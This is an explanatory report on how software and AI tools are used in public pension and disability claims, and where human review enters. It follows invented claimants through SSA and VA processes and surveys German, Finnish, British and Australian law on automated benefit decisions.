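# Human review of AI-assisted decisions in public pension and disability systems

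## How is a public pension or disability claim decided, and where does software enter?

Public pension and disability systems pay a regular income to people who have reached old age, lost a spouse or parent, or become unable to work. A government agency decides who meets the legal conditions for payment. "Caseworker" is the general term for an official who gathers evidence on a claim or decides it, though specific job titles vary and include examiner and technician.

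Caseworkers now use software at almost every stage of a claim. It files documents, summarises medical records, orders the queue and automatically grants some simple claims. An AI-assisted decision is one in which software found, summarised, ranked or scored something that the person deciding the claim relied on. Human review means that a person examines the claim or the software's output and has the power to change the result, which excludes an official who can only press "confirm".

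### Records and judgement

Old-age and survivors' pensions depend mostly on records. The agency needs to know how old the claimant is, how long they paid contributions and, for a survivor, whom they married and when that person died. A caseworker may have to resolve a disputed marriage or a gap in an earnings record, but the records ordinarily settle the claim. Disability benefits depend on judgement about medical evidence and what it means for a person's capacity to work, so competent caseworkers can reach different decisions.

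Waiting times in the United States reflect the difference. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs both kinds of benefit, processes most retirement and survivor claims within 14 days when payment is due at once, as Higham (2026) reported in *Social Security announces major change to online services*. An initial disability claim took an average of 191 days in the fiscal year ending in September 2026, down from 226 the year before. The SSA completed 7.28 million retirement, survivor and Medicare (public health insurance for older people) claims in fiscal year 2025, compared with 2.36 million initial disability claims, according to its *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals*. Yet the disability programmes take more than half of the agency's administrative budget, according to *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), a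 report by the nonpartisan National Academy of Social Insurance.

### One claim from application to review

Joan Petrak is an invented claimant. She is 53, lives in Ohio and loaded delivery vans until her back gave out. She also has depression, which she has never mentioned to a doctor.

Joan applies online. SSA redesigned its most common forms in December 2026 so that each answer determines which questions come next, and software can compare her answers with the earnings and contributions already on record. A federal field office checks the non-medical conditions, which depend on the programme. Social Security Disability Insurance requires a work record, while Supplemental Security Income goes to people in financial need. A state agency, the Disability Determination Services, applies the medical test, which is the same for both programmes. Before a caseworker there opens Joan's file, software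 may already have triaged it. Triage sorts claims by urgency, likely outcome or difficulty, to determine who handles them and when. SSA has long used predictive models to pick out initial disability claims for faster review.

Joan then names her doctors, and the state caseworker requests their records. SSA must make "every reasonable effort" to get evidence from a claimant's own medical sources before it looks elsewhere, as agency staff explained in slides for the National Academies' workshop *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record in the Context of Social Security* (2026). This is an example of the duty to investigate, which legally requires an agency to establish the facts of a claim itself, including facts that help the claimant.

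Some records still arrive by post or fax. Others come through an electronic exchange that delivers them in structured form within seconds or minutes, according to an agency official in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026). Software can then index the records, labeling each document by type, person and subject so that it reaches the right file. It can also search the file or produce an evidence summary, a machine-made digest of the records. These tools are attractive because one person's medical records can run past 1,000 pages, about 80% of them unstructured, and by one estimate cited by the National Academy of Social Insurance, half of the material repeats reports from earlier visits.

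A caseworker who reads only the summary depends on what the software picked up. Suppose a physiotherapist noted on page 640 that Joan has to lie down after an hour of sitting. If the summary omits the note, the caseworker cannot weigh it. Her depression is not in the records at all, so no software could find it there. A caseworker who talks to her and suspects that something is missing from the records can arrange a medical examination that the agency pays for.

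### The five-step test

Congress defined disability for adults as the inability to do "substantial gainful activity" because of a physical or mental impairment that doctors can establish and that will probably end in death or has lasted, or will probably last, at least 12 months. To apply this definition, caseworkers follow five steps in a set order and stop once one settles the claim. *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the steps, and SSA's *Sequential Evaluation of Title II and Title XVI Adult Disability Claims* (2024) turns them into yes-or-no questions for agency staff.

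| Step | Question | Answer that settles the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the claimant doing substantial gainful activity? | Yes: not disabled |
| 2 | Does the claimant have a severe impairment that meets the duration rule? | No: not disabled |
| 3 | Does the impairment meet or medically equal one on the agency's list? | Yes: disabled |
| 4 | Can the claimant still do their past work? | Yes: not disabled |
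| 5 | Can the claimant adjust to other work? | Yes: not disabled. No: disabled |

Joan earns nothing, so she passes the first step, where the earnings limit in 2026 is $1,690 a month for claimants who are not blind. At the second step, a scan shows damaged discs, and her back trouble has lasted 14 months. Her depression does not count yet, because a claimant's own account of symptoms cannot establish an impairment without clinical signs or laboratory findings from a doctor, psychologist or other qualified source. The third step uses a list of conditions severe enough to rule out any gainful work. Joan's back condition falls short of the list, but her claim continues because the list is used only to approve claims, not to deny them.

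The caseworker must now assess her "residual functional capacity", the most she can still do in a work setting despite her limitations. All the relevant evidence counts, including her own reports and those of people who know her. At step four, the caseworker compares the result with the demands of loading vans. Step five repeats the comparison for other jobs, taking into account her age, education and work experience.

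Some of these steps are easier to automate than others. The first compares the claimant's earnings with a limit. Much of the fifth is a lookup in SSA tables that direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" for given combinations of capacity, age, education and experience, as Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*. A computer can read such a table without error. But the entry for capacity comes from the caseworker's assessment, and the finding can change if the caseworker rates Joan fit for slightly heavier work. Software that influences this assessment, for instance by summarising the evidence, can therefore decide the claim in practice even if it isn't used in the last step. State caseworkers have also used an electronic questionnaire that leads them through the steps and records their findings but leaves the judgements to them.

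### The letter, the appeals and the later review

SSA sends Joan a letter with the result. Software can assemble such letters from stock paragraphs, and the agency told the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force that generative AI might in future help write decisions. The requirements for the letter's contents are part of due process, the fair procedure the state owes a person before or after deciding against them, including notice, reasons and a chance to be heard.

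Suppose the letter is a refusal, as it is for most initial claims. Nick Ortiz Law, a US law firm that compiled the agency's figures for fiscal 2025, puts the approval rate for these claims at 36%. Joan generally has 60 days from receiving the notice to appeal, according to the Social Security Administration's *Appeal A Decision*. If she misses the deadline without good cause, she loses the right to any further review, including in court.

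The agency has four levels of decision, which the eCFR's *Introduction* to the appeal rules lists in order:

1. The initial determination, which Joan has just received.
2. Reconsideration, in which someone who did not make the first decision looks at the claim afresh.
3. A hearing before an administrative law judge, a federal official who can take new evidence and question medical and vocational experts.
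4. Review by the Appeals Council, the last body inside the agency.

After that, she can sue in federal district court. SSA's public pages also list four appeals, but that number includes the court and excludes the initial determination.

The process is meant to be informal and non-adversarial, but it is slow. In fiscal 2025, the average reconsideration took 241 days and the average hearing decision 284. With the 226 days for an initial claim, the total is just over two years, not counting the time a claimant takes to file each appeal. By the law firm's count, the approval rate was 16% at reconsideration and 50% at the hearing.

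Glaze and colleagues describe a tool that hearing and appeals staff use to check draft decisions for roughly 30 quality problems. SSA also uses algorithms to group similar cases so that staff can specialise. Interest in such software stems partly from inconsistency among judges. For many years some judges granted 10% of their cases and others 90%, and variation remains despite some improvement. Any comparison of software with human decisions has to account for this variation.

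If Joan wins, SSA will later check whether she is still disabled, using a different sequence of steps than for new claims. The agency completed 1.36 million of these periodic reviews in fiscal 2025, including 401,000 full medical reviews. Because so many people receive benefits, an agency has to choose whom to examine closely, and a model can help. Fraud and payment controls often use a risk score, a number used to rank people or claims by their estimated likelihood of error or fraud.

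### Three kinds of software

A rules-based system applies conditions that people wrote. SSA has used one for standard online Medicare claims since December 2025, as it told staff in *Technology Assisted Adjudication (TAA) for Standard Medicare-Only Internet Claims (iClaims)* (2025). Under the January 2026 version, the claimant must, among other things, be a US citizen by birth, live in the country, prefer English, have 40 quarters of covered work and never have filed before. If every condition holds, the software takes the claim from receipt to decision letter with no person involved, which is called end-to-end automation. If any condition fails, a technician takes over. The Social Security Administration (2026) announced that by June 2026 it had processed more than 340,000 Medicare claims this way and was extending the method to certain retirement claims.

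Developers train a predictive model on past cases instead of giving it such a list of conditions, and it learns which features went along with which outcomes. Given Joan's file, it might return a probability that the claim will succeed. The model can reproduce mistakes in the past cases and the habits of the people who decided them. The National Academy of Social Insurance describes a further problem specific to disability. Many disabled people differ from what is typical in the data, and datasets often include few of them or fail to identify them as disabled.

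Language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text, can answer questions about a file, summarise it or draft a letter. Their output reads smoothly even when it is wrong, so a caseworker may have to check the records to notice an omission or an invented detail.

Some definitions of AI cover all three kinds, while others exclude simple rules. How each kind fails matters more to a claimant than whether it is called AI. An error in a written rule affects everyone who meets its conditions, and an auditor can find it by reading the rule. Errors in a predictive or language model are harder to trace because they may affect some people and not others in nearly the same position.

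### Three positions for a person

In the traditional arrangement a caseworker decides each case, with or without software to help. Joan's claim goes this way at every level.

Under the second arrangement, people handle only the exceptions. The Medicare system works this way, and its safety depends on how well the software distinguishes standard claims from unusual ones. Technicians see only the claims the software sends them, so they do not see a claim it wrongly treated as standard unless somebody complains.

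People can also check a sample of finished decisions in a quality review, as SSA does with initial determinations, reconsiderations and continuing disability reviews, according to slides by the Social Security Administration (2025). A sample can reveal a pattern that no single caseworker would see, but it does little for people whose cases are not in it, who have already received their decision letters.

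An agency can combine these positions. "A human is involved" may be true of all of them, but a person's chance of catching a given mistake differs greatly from one to another.

### Wrongful denial and wrongful award

A wrongful denial is the refusal or stopping of a benefit that is due. Most of the harm falls on the claimant. Glaze and colleagues cite an estimate that a successful disability claimant receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus Medicare. Even a denial that a judge later reverses can leave the claimant without that income for years. Nearly 110,000 applicants died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision on their appeals, and it is unknown how many were entitled to benefits.

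Appeals correct such errors only for people who file them. The approval rate for fiscal 2025 implies that SSA refused about 1.4 million claims at the first level, and it received 648,000 requests for reconsideration that year. The two counts do not cover exactly the same people, but more than half of the refusals seem to have gone unchallenged.

A wrongful award is the payment of a benefit that is not due. Public funds bear the cost at first, but the claimant may bear it later if the agency discovers the mistake and recovers the overpayment from monthly benefits the person has come to rely on. DREDF, a US disability-rights organisation, has urged SSA to cut the automatic withholding rate back to 10% and to give advance notice. People who receive money in error may not know it, and those who do have little reason to report it, so an agency must actively look for wrongful awards to find them.

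## What work do pension and disability agencies give to AI?

Pension and disability agencies use AI mainly for tasks that support decisions on claims, and they usually say that a person still makes the decision. But the software often determines some things before the caseworker starts, such as which file a letter goes into or whether the claimant needs a medical examination.

### Filing the post

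People send pension agencies letters, certificates and medical reports, often without a clear sign of which claim they belong to. Indexing software typically handles such a document in five steps:

1. A scanner turns the paper into an image. Documents that arrive online skip this step.
2. The software cleans up the image and converts it into text.
3. A model assigns the document to a type, such as a birth certificate or a hospital report, and attaches a confidence score.
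4. The software extracts the details that identify the right file, such as a name, a date or an insurance number.
5. If the scores are above a threshold that the agency has chosen, the document goes straight into the file. If not, a clerk looks at it.

Kela, Finland's national social security institution, runs a system of this kind for the rental contracts, bank statements and other papers that people attach to applications. According to the OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security*, the system processed more than 16 million attachments in 2024 and saved an estimated 38 person-years of staff time. If a person-year is 1,600 hours, the saving is about 14 seconds per attachment, so the total depends on high volume. Kela doesn't use the system to determine eligibility. It also has software that sorts customers' messages and transcribes phone calls, though staff choose whether to turn transcription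 on. Good training data is scarce in Finnish and almost absent in the Sámi languages of northern Finland, so staff still have to review these language tools' output.

The Rhineland-Palatinate branch of Germany's statutory pension insurance serves 1.5 million insured people and pays 642,000 pensions. Its software supplier, Tungsten Automation, reports in *Deutsche Rentenversicherung Has Automated Its Incoming Mail* that employees process only about 6% of cases by hand. It also reports that 80% of incoming mail is processed automatically, but doesn't reconcile the two figures. They may measure different things, and the supplier has a commercial reason to prefer the more flattering one.

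Neither figure measures how many letters reached the right file. Suppose 1,000 letters arrive and the software files 940 of them automatically. If it gets 1% of those wrong, about nine letters are misfiled and nobody notices, because the clerks read only the other 60, on which the software had low confidence. With a stricter threshold, the software might file only 800 letters. The error rate among them would probably fall, but the clerks would have 140 more letters to read.

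A misfiled letter can affect every later step in a claim. If a hospital report on Joan Petrak's back goes into another person's file, no search of her file will find it and no evidence summary will include it. Her file will still look complete to her caseworker. To find such errors, the agency has to check some of the letters that the software filed with high confidence. If 1% of those letters are misfiled, a random check of 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one error.

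Staff at Germany's Federal Employment Agency review every job advertisement processed by its AI tool, ADEST. The tool reads advertisements that employers send by email and fills in standard fields such as job title and pay scale. Staff see the original advertisement next to the proposed entries, with a confidence score for each, and can accept, change or reject them. The work used to take more than ten minutes per advertisement, and the agency estimates that ADEST has cut this by over 60%. Although ADEST does not process benefit claims, the same display would suit a pension office. It lets staff concentrate on the doubtful entries, but they may also stop reading the ones with high scores.

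Some office automation doesn't need a trained model. Koç, Weisweber and Lüttke (2021), in *Robotic Process Automation und Digitale Service-Transformation bei der DRV*, describe software robots at the federal pension insurer, Deutsche Rentenversicherung Bund, that click and enter data according to written rules. The insurer looked for tasks with simple rules, few exceptions and structured digital input, and found 26 candidates. In a trial of about ten days, one robot pre-sorted roughly 40,000 employer audits. Ordinary post doesn't meet these criteria because people write letters in their own way, so indexing it usually needs a model trained on examples.

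### Summarising the medical file

SSA's main tool for reading medical evidence is IMAGEN, short for Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation. It uses natural language processing (computer analysis of text) and predictive models to organise a claimant's records and highlight important evidence for the caseworker. The National Academy of Social Insurance reported in April 2025 that some state caseworkers used it for initial claims, reconsiderations and reviews of people already receiving benefits. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal support for improving IMAGEN and SSA's national case processing system.

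Using the same tool at both of the first two levels could lead both caseworkers to miss the same evidence. If IMAGEN fails to highlight the physiotherapist's note on page 640 of Joan's records the first time, it may fail again at reconsideration. The second caseworker's review is independent only to the extent that he or she reads beyond what the software highlights.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has published more detail about its equivalent, Automated Decision Support. VA pays compensation for disabilities connected with military service, and a percentage rating determines how much a veteran receives. A caseworker has to establish where and when the veteran served, what condition they have and how severe it is. Paul Shute, VA's former director of benefits automation, told The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that making the decision is one of the quickest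 parts of the process. Gathering and understanding the evidence causes most of the wait, so VA automated that first.

Walter Dunn is an invented veteran who already receives compensation for high blood pressure and asks for a higher rating. The Veterans Benefits Administration's *Automated Decision Support (ADS) Quick Reference Guide* (2022) sets out what happens to a claim like his. The software first checks whether his condition is one that it can handle. It then searches his electronic folder and downloads documents of more than 96 types, including treatment records, military medical records and earlier examination reports. From these it extracts key terms and compiles a summary in four parts:

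| Part of the summary | What it might contain for Dunn |
|---|---|
| Military service locations | Where he served, and when |
| Schedular evidence | Blood pressure readings to compare with VA's rating criteria |
| Other medical evidence | Related diagnoses and treatment |
| Relevant documents unavailable for automated review | A handwritten letter from his own doctor |

Each entry comes with a date, a page number and a document number, and according to an earlier guide from the Veterans Benefits Administration (2022), links take the user straight to the evidence. A caseworker can therefore check an entry in seconds. Checking for something missing takes much longer, because a missing reading has no link. The last part of the summary lists relevant documents that the software could not review, so the caseworker knows to open them. This list does not help when the software processed a document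 but missed an important fact in it.

The software also uses a set of written rules to check whether the folder contains enough medical evidence to decide the claim. If it does, the software marks the claim "Ready for Decision" and sends it to a caseworker who assigns ratings. If it does not, the software requests a medical examination or drafts a request for a caseworker to review. According to a briefing by the Department of Veterans Affairs, the software can order an examination within a day of receiving a claim, but only when it can review every condition in the claim. If Dunn added a knee injury that the software didn't cover, it would not order an examination.

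VA has extended the tool a good deal since 2022. In December 2022 it covered all 26 conditions in the PACT Act, a law that expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances. It now handles more than 170 diagnostic codes, the numbers VA uses for conditions in its rating rules. According to the department's briefing, it has reviewed more than 800 million pages of medical records. VA has also refined the rules to rely on structured data, meaning medical information already sorted into labelled fields, such as a blood pressure reading with a date. VA found that this data gave highly reliable results. Evidence in a doctor's free-form letter is harder for such a system to use, even if it describes the veteran's condition better.

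Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the tool "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim" (Government Executive, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, 2026). It assembles the evidence and shows staff which requirements a claim has already satisfied. It can check, for example, whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, which can lead VA to presume that service caused a condition. Sandra Flint, another official, said caseworkers can find information that the tool seems to lack. The 2022 guide also says that caseworkers still review all relevant evidence.

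Devlin's description is accurate for the final decision, but judging whether there is sufficient evidence is also a kind of decision. If the software wrongly finds enough evidence, Dunn's claim reaches the caseworker already marked as ready, and Dunn may never have the examination that would have shown how severe his condition is. The caseworker can still order one, but has to disagree with the label to do so. The title of the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) indicates that VA has also automated the decision itself for some survivors' claims.

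Jason Anderson, who decided ratings at VA until May 2025, found the tool "really hit or miss". He could process more claims with it, but he often had to find what it had missed or correct an error. His experience alone can't show how often this happens. A VA Office of Inspector General audit of the blood pressure summaries also examined the problem.

Doctors are beginning to use AI to write the records themselves. In April 2026 the National Academies held a workshop on systems that create or edit medical records and on how SSA might recognise and weigh the records they produce. A summary tool may therefore work from a note that another program drafted. If that program left out what Joan told her doctor about lying down after an hour, IMAGEN can't highlight it, and a caseworker who reads all 1,000 pages won't find it either.

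### Ordering the queue

Most agencies have more claims than their caseworkers can decide at once. Deciding claims in order of arrival is simple, but it makes a person whose claim is almost certain to succeed wait behind hundreds that need months of investigation.

In the Quick Disability Determinations process of the Social Security Administration (SSA), a predictive model screens initial applications for a high likelihood of approval and medical evidence that is easy to obtain, according to the agency's AI inventory (2024). SSA derives the scores from application forms completed by millions of earlier applicants, and it regularly updates the model as applications change. A high score moves a claim forward for faster processing but does not approve it. Claims without a high score go through the normal process.

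The model flags claims that are likely to be approved so that caseworkers can read them early. A caseworker can refuse a weak claim that it flags by mistake, but a claimant whose strong claim it misses waits in the ordinary queue and probably never learns that a faster route existed. Joan would probably be in that queue anyway, because a claim for a back problem like hers depends on a close assessment of what she can still do.

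Requiring evidence that is easy to obtain can speed up decisions, but it can also disadvantage people with little access to doctors. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that some applicants bring very little medical evidence because they have no insurance, live far from medical facilities or have been homeless. Their impairments may be just as severe as those of people with full records. A model that selects claims with readily available evidence will tend to leave these applicants in the slower queue, even though nobody has judged their claims weak.

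German pension insurers are working on triage too. A contract notice, Deutsche Rentenversicherung Berlin-Brandenburg's *Erstellung, Pflege und Weiterentwicklung der KI-Anwendung PIA* (2026), is for developing and maintaining an AI application for "prioritisation in the application process". The federal insurer's best-known AI project, KIRA, concerns employers, not claimants. Wichman (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) für eine leistungsfähige Arbeits- und Sozialverwaltung*, explains that the insurer carries out around 400,000 employer audits a year with 1,724 staff, who have on average less than a day for each. KIRA is meant to scan the data that employers submit and flag unusual amounts or missing documents for auditors. They could then finish audits without irregularities quickly and spend more time on difficult ones.

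Deutsche Rentenversicherung Bund (2025) asked the German parliament for a legal basis that would let all the pension insurers use KIRA. It also proposed that social security bodies should, as a rule, use only AI models that they train and supervise themselves, and that outside contractors should see only anonymised or pseudonymised data. Its reasons included the risks of depending on a supplier and losing control over personal data.

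#### Choosing whom to review again

SSA also uses statistical models to choose which disability beneficiaries should have a full medical review. The models score people by how likely such a review is to find that they no longer qualify. SSA generally sends the cases of people with high scores to a state caseworker for a full review. It mails many people with low scores a short questionnaire instead, and their answers can still lead to a full review. SSA carries out most periodic reviews by questionnaire.

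A high score here leads to more scrutiny, whereas in Quick Disability Determinations it leads to a faster decision. The beneficiary has to find doctors and attend appointments, and may worry for months about losing the income. Only a caseworker's review can lead to a finding that a disability has ended, but the score largely determines who faces that review. It also largely determines whose wrongful award goes unnoticed because a questionnaire raised no concerns. Fraud risk scores rank people in a similar way, but they predict cheating or error rather than a change in health.

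#### A model that predicted too many approvals

SSA's appeals office built a model to prioritize likely approvals among cases pending at the hearing level. Glaze and colleagues report that the model estimated the probability of an award from basic case data, such as fields in the case management system, without using the medical evidence. Staff generally worked on cases with higher scores first. The office did not show the scores to the people deciding the cases, to avoid influencing them.

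The model was badly calibrated, meaning its probabilities did not match how often awards happened. It classed about 10% of cases as likely awards, while the actual rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. That rate presumably counts only some awards, because it is far below the 50% approval rate for hearings in fiscal 2025. SSA officials still found the model useful for ordering the queue.

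Ordering a queue requires only a ranking of the cases. Suppose 1,000 cases are waiting and 30 will end in an award. The model marks 100 as likely awards, including 24 of the 30. It is wrong about 76 of the cases it marked, but 24% of the marked cases end in an award, compared with 0.7% of the other 900.

If SSA decides 50 cases a week in random order, a successful claimant waits ten weeks on average. If it takes the marked cases first, 24 of the 30 successful claimants wait only about a week. The model would be just as useful for ordering cases if it had given every marked case a probability of 90%, because the order would stay the same, but using those probabilities to grant or refuse claims would be unsafe.

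The method behind the model, naive Bayes, is known for this combination of poor probabilities and reasonable rankings. It starts with the overall odds of an award and multiplies them by a factor for each feature of the case:

*odds of an award = overall odds × factor for feature 1 × factor for feature 2 × …*

Each factor is the feature's frequency among successful cases divided by its frequency among unsuccessful ones. With an award rate of 3%, the overall odds are 3 to 97, or about 0.031. If a feature is five times as common among successful cases, the odds rise to 0.155, or a probability of 13%.

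The method is "naive" because it treats every feature as separate evidence. Suppose the database has a second field that almost always accompanies the first and adds nothing new. The model multiplies the odds by five again and arrives at 44%, although the true probability is still 13%. Cases with the feature still rank above cases without it, but far too many now look like probable awards. This double counting could explain SSA's overestimate, though other causes are possible.

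Deciding high-scoring cases first makes some other claimants wait longer. In the example, six people with good claims are among the 900 unmarked cases, and they wait 11 weeks on average instead of ten. The delay grows as new cases arrive, because those with high scores go ahead of them. If SSA ranked every case by score and always took the highest, it might never reach a case at the bottom. A rule that moves a case forward after a fixed time would prevent this. People whose claims will fail also need an answer, since they ordinarily cannot go to court until the agency has finished with their claims.

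Hiding the scores from caseworkers only partly protects these people. A caseworker who cannot see that the model rated a claim at 2% may still notice over time that the cases arriving first succeed more often, and so guess roughly how the model rated a claim from its place in the queue. Mixing in some randomly chosen cases would make those guesses less reliable and would also show how many good claims the model had ranked too low.

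The office later extended the model to find possible wrongful denials, meaning claims that SSA had dismissed on procedural grounds but that would otherwise have led to an award.

The office also ran a temporary project that grouped similar appeals into small batches so that staff would not have to research the same rules for each case. SSA had interpreted federal administrative law as ruling out specialised units for particular types of case, so the same employees handled the same work in a different order. The change appeared to reduce processing time and the number of cases that staff had to redo.

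### Checking a draft decision

SSA's hearing and appeals staff use a tool called Insight to analyze written decisions. At the hearing level, a judge usually instructs a decision writer, who drafts the decision and sends it back to the judge. The writer can now run Insight on the draft before anyone signs it. At the Appeals Council, staff run it on decisions that judges have already issued, to help find problems before recommending what to do with the appeal.

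The software extracts the findings and reasoning from the text. It then compares them with other information about the claimant from SSA's databases, using a mixture of written rules and trained models. Finally, it lists possible problems, which fall into roughly 30 types.

Joan's case shows how one of these checks might help. She was 53 when she applied but could be 55 after an initial decision, a reconsideration and a hearing. SSA's tables for the fifth step of the disability test are more favourable from that age. A writer who takes her age from the original application could cite the wrong rule and turn an approval into a denial. Insight can compare the rule in the draft with her date of birth in the database and flag the mismatch.

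The appeals office had reason to think such checks would be useful. Glaze and colleagues report that the office found nearly all the errors it examined were inadvertent. Judges and staff had developed shortcuts that skipped parts of the required analysis. These usually led to an acceptable result, but occasionally did not. A reminder can correct that kind of mistake more easily than it can settle a real disagreement about the evidence.

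Insight works well partly because disability decisions are uniform. The five-step test prescribes which findings a decision must contain and in what order, and staff write from templates that follow it. The software can therefore locate the finding on past work, for example, without interpreting completely unstructured text. Such a tool would be harder to build for a benefit system with less structured decisions.

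The tool's main limit is that it checks the decision and some case data, not the whole medical file. It can flag a finding that the draft fails to explain. But if the judge overlooked page 640 and the draft is consistent without it, the tool would miss the error, so a decision can pass every check and still be wrong about how long Joan can sit.

SSA staff alone decide how to respond to a flag. Insight does not decide any part of a claim or recommend a particular correction, and users see an on-screen reminder to treat its output as a starting point for their own analysis. SSA first offered it to a group of appeals staff for voluntary use in early 2017. Most of those who answered a survey found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. SSA extended it to all appeals staff later that year and to hearings in late 2018. Glaze and colleagues note that formal evaluations of Insight's effect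 on accuracy have been limited.

### What the public lists of AI tools reveal

US federal agencies publish inventories of the AI they use or plan to use. These inventories are the easiest way to find out that a tool exists, but they can be confusing.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) now calls AI "super intelligence (SI)" on its website. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, but SSA does not use the term that way. According to *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the agency has used SI for more than 20 years, so the term includes predictive models much older than today's language models. The linked strategy and inventory still have "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles.

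VA's 2025 AI inventory has 367 entries, 28 of them for processing government benefits. Government Executive found that most of those 28 were not yet in use. The count is a poor measure of their importance because Automated Decision Support, which helps with claims across much of the rating system, is a single entry.

The inventory also included Smart Ratings Recommendation, a planned tool that would propose a disability rating for a caseworker to review and approve. Caseworkers using Automated Decision Support have to work out the rating from the evidence, and might notice in doing so that something is missing. If they were shown a proposed rating instead, the quickest course would be to approve it. A VA spokesman told The War Horse that the department had paused the project indefinitely and had no release date.

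Inventories do not always make clear whether a tool is in use. At the April 2026 hearing, a congressman said that VA had been piloting AI since August 2025 to fill in disability questionnaires from veterans' medical records, reducing the need for in-person examinations. VA's website listed a similar program as not yet deployed. The two may be different programs, or VA may use "not yet deployed" for a pilot that already affects real claims.

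The OECD found even less public information in the three European cases it studied, which included Kela and the German employment agency. None of the institutions kept a public register of its AI systems. Germany's labour and social security authorities have adopted voluntary guidelines on AI, and Wichman writes that people should be able to understand how a decision about them was made and what part AI played in it.

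To find out whether software handled his own claim, Walter Dunn or his representative has to look in his VA folder, because an inventory doesn't include that information. According to answers the Veterans Benefits Administration (2022) prepared for veterans' representatives, if Automated Decision Support processed any of his conditions, the folder will contain a summary listing them.

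## Which decisions does the law reserve for a person?

Agencies often present human decision-making as their own policy, but whether the law requires them to involve a person depends on the country and sometimes on the kind of data in the file. The US Congress has asked VA to keep its employees in charge but has given claimants no way to enforce this. German law allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, while British and Australian statutes let a computer decide almost any benefit claim. EU data protection law prohibits significant decisions made entirely by machine, but its exceptions are broad enough to cover many benefit decisions.

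### The PACT Act: principles in a plan

*Public Law 117-168* (2022), the PACT Act, let the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) spend money from a new fund on automating claims. Section 701(b) lists nine principles for this automation, two of which concern who decides. Automation of any process for analysing or determining claims "should not be end-to-end or lack intermediation", and VA employees should continue to approve claims and grant benefits. Under other principles, automation should not weaken due process or VA's duties to assist and notify claimants, or reduce the workforce.

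Congress ordered VA to send congressional committees, within 180 days, a five-year plan for modernising its benefits computer systems, including a description of how VA "intends to incorporate" these principles. It did not order VA to follow them. VA would clearly break the law if it sent no plan or left out the description. It would be much harder to argue that section 701(b) makes an automated grant unlawful, because the section contains no penalty for VA and no remedy for a claimant. The plan also covers only fiscal years 2023 to 2027.

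An earlier bill, the *Department of Veterans Affairs Principles of Benefits Automation Act*, passed the US House in May 2022 with almost the same list of principles. It presented them as a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force, and also asked for a plan. The final law kept only the plan, but its drafters added the words "or lack intermediation", perhaps to cover processes in which a person takes some minor step but nobody examines the claim.

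Committees can still question officials about the plan or withhold money, but only if the plan describes what VA is doing. The VA Office of Inspector General found that the plan did not disclose that VA was already using full automation to grant some survivors' claims.

### Germany: when a case calls for an official

Section 31a of Social Code Book X, which governs procedure in German social administration, has been in force since January 2017. The text in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *SGB X* allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must then take account of relevant facts the claimant has provided that the automatic procedure would not pick up.

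An administrative act is a binding decision in an individual case, so the term covers refusals as well as awards. If a widow applying for a survivor's pension writes in a comment box that the register shows the wrong wedding date, software that reads only the date field would calculate her pension from the wrong date. Under section 31a, the insurer has to deal with her comment. The simplest way to do this is to have the software stop whenever the box contains text and pass the claim to a caseworker.

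This protection depends on the design of the form. If the insurer removed the comment box, it would receive fewer such statements and find fewer reasons to involve an official. Section 20 of the same code limits this tactic by imposing a duty to investigate. But software ordinarily makes the first check for unusual features, so officials can miss wrongly sorted cases here, as they can in SSA's Medicare system.

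Other German rules are stricter. Under a bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state's parliament, full automation in general administration would need a specific legal provision and could not extend to decisions involving discretion. The rule for broadcasting fees, printed in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, also excludes decisions that leave the authority any discretion or margin of judgement. Section 31a does not exclude such decisions. An old-age pension calculated from a complete contribution record usually gives an official no reason to intervene. A disability pension that depends on conflicting medical reports would seem to give one every time, but the section leaves that to interpretation.

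### Britain and Australia: the computer as decision-maker

Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* allows either an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make benefit decisions. The rule covers the state pension, war pensions, Universal Credit and the main disability benefits, and it applies to refusals as well as grants. The responsible officer need not look at any particular claim. A contractor's computer may also make any decision that the contractor is allowed to make.

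The UK's Department for Work and Pensions told the law reform charity JUSTICE that it automates rules-based processing steps but does not make automated decisions. JUSTICE nevertheless concluded in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in decisions. Both can be true, because a caseworker who relies on a wrong figure from an automated step still makes the decision.

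Section 2 leaves the other limits on public bodies in place. *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, warns that a lack of human oversight may amount to unlawful delegation or to fettering of discretion (applying a fixed rule where the law calls for judgement). Section 2 probably weakens the delegation argument for the benefits it covers. The fettering argument remains, because a decision that requires judgement still requires it when the law permits the use of a computer.

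Section 6A of Australia's *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* gives a similar permission. It lets the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, use computer programs "for any purposes for which the Secretary may make decisions", according to *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a set of slides by the law firm HWL Ebsworth. The law treats the program's decision as the Secretary's own, so claimants can appeal against it like any other decision. But this does not guarantee that an official has read the file. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still cites section 6A in its staff manual.

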